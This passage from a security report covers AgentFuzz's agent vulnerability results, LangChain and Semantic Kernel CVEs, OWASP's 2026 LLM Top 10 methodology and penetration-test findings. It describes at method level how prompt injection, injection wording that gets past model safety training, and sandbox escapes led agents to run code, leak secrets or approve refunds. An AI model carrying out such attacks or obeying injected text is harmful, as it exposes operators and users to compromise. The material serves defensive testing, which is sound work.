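AgentFuzz had five minutes for each sink. The whole search took 69 hours of processor time, or about two hours per vulnerability, and model fees averaged no more than $6.90 per agent.

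### What AgentFuzz found and missed

Liu, Zhang and colleagues checked every finding by hand, replacing the harmless instruction with a real attack on their own copy of the agent. All 34 vulnerabilities were exploitable, and they affected 14 of the 20 agents. In some cases the researchers had to add prompt injection wording to get past the model's instructions or safety training, or use a Python trick to escape a sandbox. Adding up their results by type of sink gives this table:

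| Sink | Vulnerabilities | Needed injection wording | Needed a sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| Fetching a web address | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Running a system command | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Querying a database | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Filling in a template | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 14 | 5 |

None of the ten server-side request forgery flaws, which involve fetching web addresses, needed injection wording to exploit. The video application that Microsoft's team tested had the same type of flaw. A request to open an address probably looks ordinary to the model, whereas a system command can look like an attack. The model's refusals therefore seem to give little protection against these forgeries.

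The researchers also ran LLMSmith on the same agents. It reported 342 vulnerabilities, but only ten were real, and AgentFuzz had found all ten. A large gap in precision is expected because LLMSmith's static analysis reports possible paths, while AgentFuzz reports only those it has triggered. LLMSmith missed 25 known vulnerabilities, 16 because it looks for only three dangerous functions and nine because they involved indirect calls it could not trace. A longer list of functions would have narrowed the gap in the number of flaws found.

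The vulnerabilities that AgentFuzz missed are harder to count. The researchers reviewed a random sample of 83 calls that it had classified as safe. In 78, users could not control the input, and in four, strict checks protected the sink. The remaining call was a real vulnerability in Devika, an agent that stores the attacker's text and runs it only after a second message. If the sample is typical, AgentFuzz missed about ten vulnerabilities among the 20 agents, although one case in 83 is too little evidence for a precise estimate. The researchers calculated the published recall of 97% from a list of only 35 known vulnerabilities. With ten more misses, recall would be about 77%.

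The sample consisted of open-source agents with a web interface and more than 1,000 GitHub stars (user bookmarks). The results are weak evidence about closed-source commercial products, which AgentFuzz can't test without their source code. The researchers also chose some of AgentFuzz's settings using agents from the same sample, which may have improved the results slightly. They tested only single user messages, but a malicious document or email could lead to the same sinks. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) extends greybox fuzzing to vulnerabilities that involve several tools.

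Many developers had relied on prompts for protection. The system prompt in Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, included an instruction to reject requests with security risks, but the researchers found an exploitable flaw anyway. They recommend avoiding dangerous functions where a safer one exists, isolating those that remain, and checking the input if isolation is impractical.

### LangChain's serialisation flaw

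Model output can also be dangerous when the application treats it as data. In December 2025, Security Affairs' *LangChain core vulnerability allows prompt injection and data exposure* reported on CVE-2025-68664, a LangChain vulnerability that researcher Yarden Porat found and named LangGrinch.

The flaw was in serialisation, which turns an object in a running program, such as a chat message, into text that the program can store or send. Deserialisation rebuilds the object from the text. LangChain uses a reserved key to mark its own objects in this text. If ordinary data contains the same key, the serialiser has to escape it, or label it as plain data. LangChain's serialiser didn't do this, so an attacker could supply data that LangChain later rebuilt as one of its own objects.

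According to GitHub's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), the most common attack route was extra fields in the model's response, which an attacker can influence by prompt injection. When LangChain rebuilt an object that stood for a secret, such as a password for a paid service, by default it filled in the real secret from the server's environment variables. An attacker could also make LangChain create other objects from its approved list, some of which send network requests or open files when created.

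The fix escapes the reserved key. By default, LangChain now also rebuilds only objects on a shorter list, does not fill in secrets, and blocks a type of template that can run code. GitLab lists a similar flaw in the JavaScript version, CVE-2025-68665.

The first repair was incomplete. In May 2026, GitHub's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) described CVE-2026-44843, in which some older LangChain features still rebuilt any object on the full approved list. An attacker could use the flaw to insert false messages into a stored chat history, for example. LangChain tightened the loading code, began retiring the older features, and closed a way around the escaping in the same release. Applications that reduced each request to plain text before passing it to LangChain were probably safe.

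### Two flaws in Semantic Kernel

In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws its researchers had found in Semantic Kernel, its framework for AI agents. They demonstrated one with an agent that searches for hotels. The model supplied a city name, and the framework inserted it into a line of Python, then ran that line with `eval`. As in SQL injection, a specially written city name could end the quoted text and continue as code. A single prompt made the agent open a program on its host computer.

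Semantic Kernel's developers had expected this kind of attack. Their code accepted only a single expression, rejected a list of dangerous names and removed Python's built-in functions. But the list was incomplete, and an attacker could reach the removed functions through ordinary Python objects. The patch allows only simple comparisons, logic, arithmetic and approved functions, like the restricted parser for the calculator. It also blocks access to Python's internal structure. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) recorded the patch on 19 February and recommended that anyone unable to install it avoid using this search feature in live products.

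The other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, made a sandbox ineffective. Semantic Kernel ran Python code from the model in an isolated container in the cloud, and a helper function on the host computer copied files out of the container. A developer had accidentally marked this function as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where on the host to save the file. An injected prompt could get the model to write a malicious program inside the container and copy it to the host's Windows Startup folder, so that it would run the next time someone signed in.

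Microsoft removed the marking so that the model can no longer call the function. When a developer's code calls it, the framework now checks that the file will go to a permitted folder. The upload function could copy any file from the host into the container, so Microsoft added a similar check, but developers have to switch it on.

A container protects only what is outside it, and only if none of the agent's tools can bypass it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker who runs code inside a container may still find the agent's password for its language model. Other parts of the agent may run outside the container. Auto-GPT's container had kept the paths LLMSmith found from becoming vulnerabilities, but AgentFuzz later found three flaws elsewhere in the project, two in templates and one in fetching web addresses.

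The table gives the affected versions of both frameworks:

| CVE | Software | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68664 | LangChain core, Python | Before 0.3.81, and 1.0.0 to 1.2.4 | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
| CVE-2025-68665 | LangChain core, JavaScript | Before 0.3.80, and from 1.0.0 until 1.1.8 | 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 |
| CVE-2026-44843 | LangChain core, Python | Before 0.3.85, and 1.0.0 to 1.3.2 | 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 |
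| CVE-2026-26030 | Semantic Kernel, Python | Before 1.39.4 | 1.39.4 |
| CVE-2026-25592 | Semantic Kernel, .NET | Before 1.71.0 | 1.71.0 |

Similar flaws keep appearing. In June 2026, Microsoft reported a chain of flaws, starting with untrusted web content, in AutoGen Studio, its open-source program for prototyping agents. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 116 vulnerabilities from LLM applications and the software around them to test how well language models can repair them.

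### Testing the code without the model

These flaws suit classical penetration testing because each has a location in the code, behaves the same way every time and can be patched. A tester can remove the model's randomness by replacing the model with a few lines of code that always return the same text. For the calculator, that text could be a harmless instruction to print an unusual word. The calculator prints the word before the repair, and its parser rejects the instruction afterwards. One run confirms the result for that input, and developers can repeat the test automatically whenever they change the code.

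The retest should also include variations of the original attack, since LangChain's first fix could be bypassed. This is easier with an allowlist because testers can try each kind of instruction missing from the list and check that the parser rejects it. With a blocklist, they have to search for dangerous instructions that the developers forgot to block.

Companies can find known flaws by comparing their installed software versions with published advisories. But an application that uses an affected version is not always vulnerable. CVE-2026-26030, for example, matters only if the agent uses the in-memory search with its default filter and an attacker can influence the agent's input. Updating is usually quicker than proving that these conditions do not apply.

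Testers can practise on the vulnerable hotel agent, which Microsoft has published as an exercise. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026), a study of classic web vulnerabilities in LLM applications, also comes with an open-source test application.

### Getting the model to write the attack

A test with a fixed answer proves that the code is vulnerable, but a real attacker still has to make the model produce that answer. AgentFuzz's results all come from agents using GPT-4o at temperature zero, and the same prompts might work more or less often on a newer model. The surrounding prompt can also affect whether an attack works. Liu, Deng and colleagues found that PandasAI's long built-in instructions often distracted the model from a short attack, although nobody had designed them as a defence.

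The severity score for CVE-2025-68664 rates the attack as easy, but the scoring system does not measure how often a particular model would write the data the attack needs.

A finding should therefore report both how often the software runs the test instruction when it receives it and how often the model writes that instruction. For the calculator, it might state that the evaluator ran the instruction every time and that the model wrote it in 3 of 100 attempts. The developer should repair the evaluator even if the model never wrote the instruction during testing, because a different prompt or a new model could produce it.

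Patching also does not reveal whether someone exploited the flaw earlier. For Semantic Kernel, Microsoft advises companies to work out when they ran a vulnerable version and search records from that period for signs of an intrusion, such as the agent unexpectedly starting a command line. These records can show what ran on the server even if nobody saved the prompt that caused it.

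## OWASP's record of 6,639 incidents

Testers with limited time need to know not only what can go wrong in an LLM application but also what goes wrong most often. In August 2026, OWASP released the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks. OWASP (2026) says hundreds of AI security experts helped develop it. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes, while this one also used incident data. Prompt injection ranks first overall, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone.

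### How OWASP built the ranking

The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, then built classifiers to sort them by type of risk. In an interview with the security company ReversingLabs, project co-chair Steve Wilson said that 6,639 of the records contained enough detail to classify, which leaves 1,075 (about 14%) that did not.

"Incident" has a broad meaning here. A vulnerability database lists flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, so EchoLeak can count as an incident even though Microsoft said nobody had used it. A harm database lists events, many of which involve no attacker. The count also ignores the scale of each incident. In March 2026, people downloaded a malicious release of LiteLLM nearly 47,000 times in three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security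 failures in production* (2026). A database could list that as one record, just as it could list a chatbot's false answer to one customer.

The choice of databases can therefore change the result. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* is a public collection of similar size, though this does not establish that OWASP used it. It combines real breaches with CVEs and attacks that researchers have only demonstrated. It also has one entry for each probe in the testing tool garak, so a new probe would raise the count even without an attack. Its announcement gives a total of 7,725 entries, each labelled as curated, reviewed or automatically processed.

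OWASP gave the vote 75% of the weight in its ranking and the incident data 25%. The project leads did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh practitioners' judgment, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The incident data's weight was still enough to change a risk's rank when votes and incidents differed sharply.

A simplified example with invented scores shows how much the weights matter. Suppose prompt injection scores 10 out of 10 in the vote and 1 on incidents, while misinformation scores 3 and 9:

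injection = 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75

misinformation = 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 9 = 4.5

Injection's first place mainly reflects expert opinion. With equal weights, injection would score 5.5 and misinformation 6, so their order would reverse.

### Where votes and incidents disagree

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input overrides the application's intended instructions |
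| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The application reveals data to someone who should not have it |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A model, dataset or software package from outside contains a flaw or malicious change |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | An attacker corrupts a model or the data it uses |
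| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Someone can run up large costs or exhaust the service |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The output is wrong but credible enough for people or software to act on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Users can discover system prompts, tool descriptions or other hidden text |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in similarity search let an attacker alter results or learn about other people's documents |
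| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Misinformation was among the leading categories by number of incidents, but voters put it near the bottom. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls this the widest gap in the list. The sources may explain part of the gap, because anyone who reads a chatbot's false answer can report it, whereas a hidden instruction in an email may go unnoticed. But false output has also become more dangerous now that agents act on it. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it.

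*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security company Mend.io, concludes from the gap that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. A count of incidents cannot show how expensive they were, but it does suggest that a test made up only of attacks will miss a common kind of failure.

The votes closely matched the incident data on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Unbounded consumption rose four places mainly because practitioners had become more worried about costs.

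Improper output handling fell furthest, from fifth to tenth, although OWASP widened the category to include risks such as chat windows that load images automatically. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec project, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent, not because output handling had become safe. Output handling is still worth testing, because the attack on Copilot and most of the flaws that AgentFuzz found depended on software that trusted a model's output.

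### Whether defence explains the low count

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the explanation in OWASP's report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This probably explains some of the gap, since companies rarely publish details of attacks they have blocked.

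The count can't confirm the explanation, because it would look the same if few people had attacked. Ten incidents could result from 10,000 attempts with a 0.1% success rate or from 100 attempts with a 10% success rate. Telling these cases apart requires data on failed attempts, or a comparison between well-defended and poorly defended companies.

There are also reasons to doubt that defence is the main explanation. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet those leaks rank high by both votes and incidents. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* reports that, according to OWASP's own guidance, there is no reliable way to prevent injection, and Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the defences they tested. Defence doesn't easily explain a shortage of vulnerability records either, because researchers can publish a flaw that no attacker has used, and greater effort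 against injection should, if anything, produce more of those records.

No earlier edition of the OWASP list had incident data for comparison, so the list doesn't support the claim in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the testing firm Citadelo, that real exploitation of prompt injection is "increasingly rare".

Under-reporting is another possible cause. Vulnerability databases suit flaws in a particular version of a program, and a model's tendency to follow planted text often doesn't fit that form. OpenAI, for example, closed Rehberger's report of planted memories as a "Model Safety Issue" instead of a security vulnerability. A provider can also fix a hosted service without customers having to install anything, so it has less reason to publish an advisory. New laws may not change this soon, as Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted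 to do*, describes the European reporting duty that began in September 2026 as aimed at other problems.

Victims also can't report an attack they never notice. An injected instruction may leave only an ordinary tool request in the logs, and a planted memory may have no effect for weeks. A company that later discovers leaked data may not have kept the text the model read, so it may be able to report the leak but not the cause.

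Even a complete report of an injection attack can end up in a different category. According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), OWASP arranges the ten risks in three layers. Injection is a way into the system, excessive agency and improper output handling help the attack spread, and sensitive information disclosure is one of the final effects. EchoLeak involved all three layers. If a classifier has to choose one category for such a case, it may choose the effect. For example, if injection had started 900 of the 6,639 incidents but the classifier recognised it in only a third of them, only 300 would be counted as injection.

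Another OWASP report, a 2026 study of AI agents, supports this explanation. According to Help Net Security's summary, prompt injection links most of the incidents in the study, and OWASP maps injection to six of the ten risks on its separate list for agents. The study covers different cases, so it doesn't prove that the classifiers made mistakes. OWASP could check by having people read a few hundred randomly chosen records from the disclosure category and count how many began with an injection.

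Finally, prompt injection may be a smaller risk than practitioners believe. Security researchers, not criminals, carried out most of the known attacks on assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT, and in many applications a successful injection gains the attacker little. Some of the people who warn about the risk also have a commercial interest in it. According to OWASP (2026), the project's new sponsors include WitnessAI and Evoke Security, which sell AI security products, and Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam. The vote could still be right, but these are reasons to want evidence from outside it.

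Misclassification and missing reports are better-supported explanations for the low count than the effect of defences, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. The count is therefore weak evidence that the risk is either low or high.

### What testing firms have found

Penetration testing firms can find flaws that no criminal has exploited and no victim has reported. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the firm completed more than 100 assessments of systems with generative AI in 2025 and "frequently" found prompt injection.

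One client, an online pharmacy, had an assistant that answered questions from a store of drug information sheets. A filter checked each prompt for attacks, but Kroll's testers got past it and made the assistant give inaccurate drug information. Another client, a retailer, used AI to compare customers' photographed receipts with its sales records and issue refunds. When the testers placed text over the image of a receipt, the system immediately approved a refund that it should have sent to a person for review. It would be safer to have ordinary code check the purchase and the amount before issuing a refund than to rely on a model's reading of a picture supplied by the customer.

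These results suggest that defences do not usually stop injection. The number of incidents could still be low, because professional testers may be more skilled than most attackers, and attackers may never target many of the flaws that testers find.

Kroll does not give the share of applications with serious flaws or say how many flaws its clients repaired. "Frequently" could mean 30% of assessments or 90%, so Kroll's results can't be compared numerically with OWASP's. Kroll also sells these tests and chose which cases to describe. Its clients chose to pay for an assessment. They may be more careful than average or have unusually risky applications, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

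Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI applications, is similarly vague. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, says the new ranking closely matches what Akamai sees, and cites the company's research on more than 170 real assistants. Some assistants refused direct requests for sensitive data but still described their tools and limits, which helps an attacker plan. Meiri doesn't say how many, and the article also advertises a detector for this kind of probing.

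Firms that publish rates need to explain what they counted. Suppose a firm tests 100 applications and finds 60 serious flaws in 25 of them. It retests 20 of those flaws and finds that developers have fixed 15. The firm could truthfully report that 25% of applications had a serious flaw. It could also report a repair rate of 75%, counting only retested flaws, or a confirmed repair rate of 25%, counting all 60. The two repair rates differ because the second includes the 40 flaws that the firm didn't retest. If a client fixes one of those flaws without paying for a retest, the firm's records don't show the fix.

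### Where to spend limited time

A general ranking covers many applications, so its order may not fit the one a tester has to examine. Vector and embedding weaknesses don't matter in an application without similarity search, and excessive agency matters much more in a refund system than in a program that only suggests document titles. HackerDNA, which sells security training, recommends testing in order of potential damage and leaving jailbreaks through the chat box until last.

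Tools and permissions are a good place to start testing, because both the votes and the incidents point to excessive agency and a tester can check permissions in the code. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects that restricting agents also limits their ability to find and repair their own faults. Testers can partly settle this for a particular application by removing one permission at a time. If the application still does its job without a permission, that permission is excessive.

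The next priority is indirect injection through every source that an outsider can influence. Kroll's findings justify the time, even though the public count of such incidents is low. The tester should concentrate on sources that can trigger the most harmful tools, such as the receipt image in the refund system.

Output handling is important, but it takes relatively little time to test because the tester can check it without running the model. Hidden context is also quick to check if the client provides it. The tester searches the system prompt and tool descriptions for passwords and for rules that no code enforces.

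Testing for misinformation requires cases with no attacker, which a conventional penetration test would probably leave out. A tester could ask the refund system about an order that doesn't exist, or give it two documents with different refund limits, and check whether the glue code acts on a wrong answer. These tests take longer to judge because someone has to know the right answer.

The company's own records may be more useful than any public count. They can include failed attacks and false answers that staff corrected, which usually don't reach public databases. The company can also use them to identify earlier findings that nobody has retested, which are often the serious flaws that take the least work to check.
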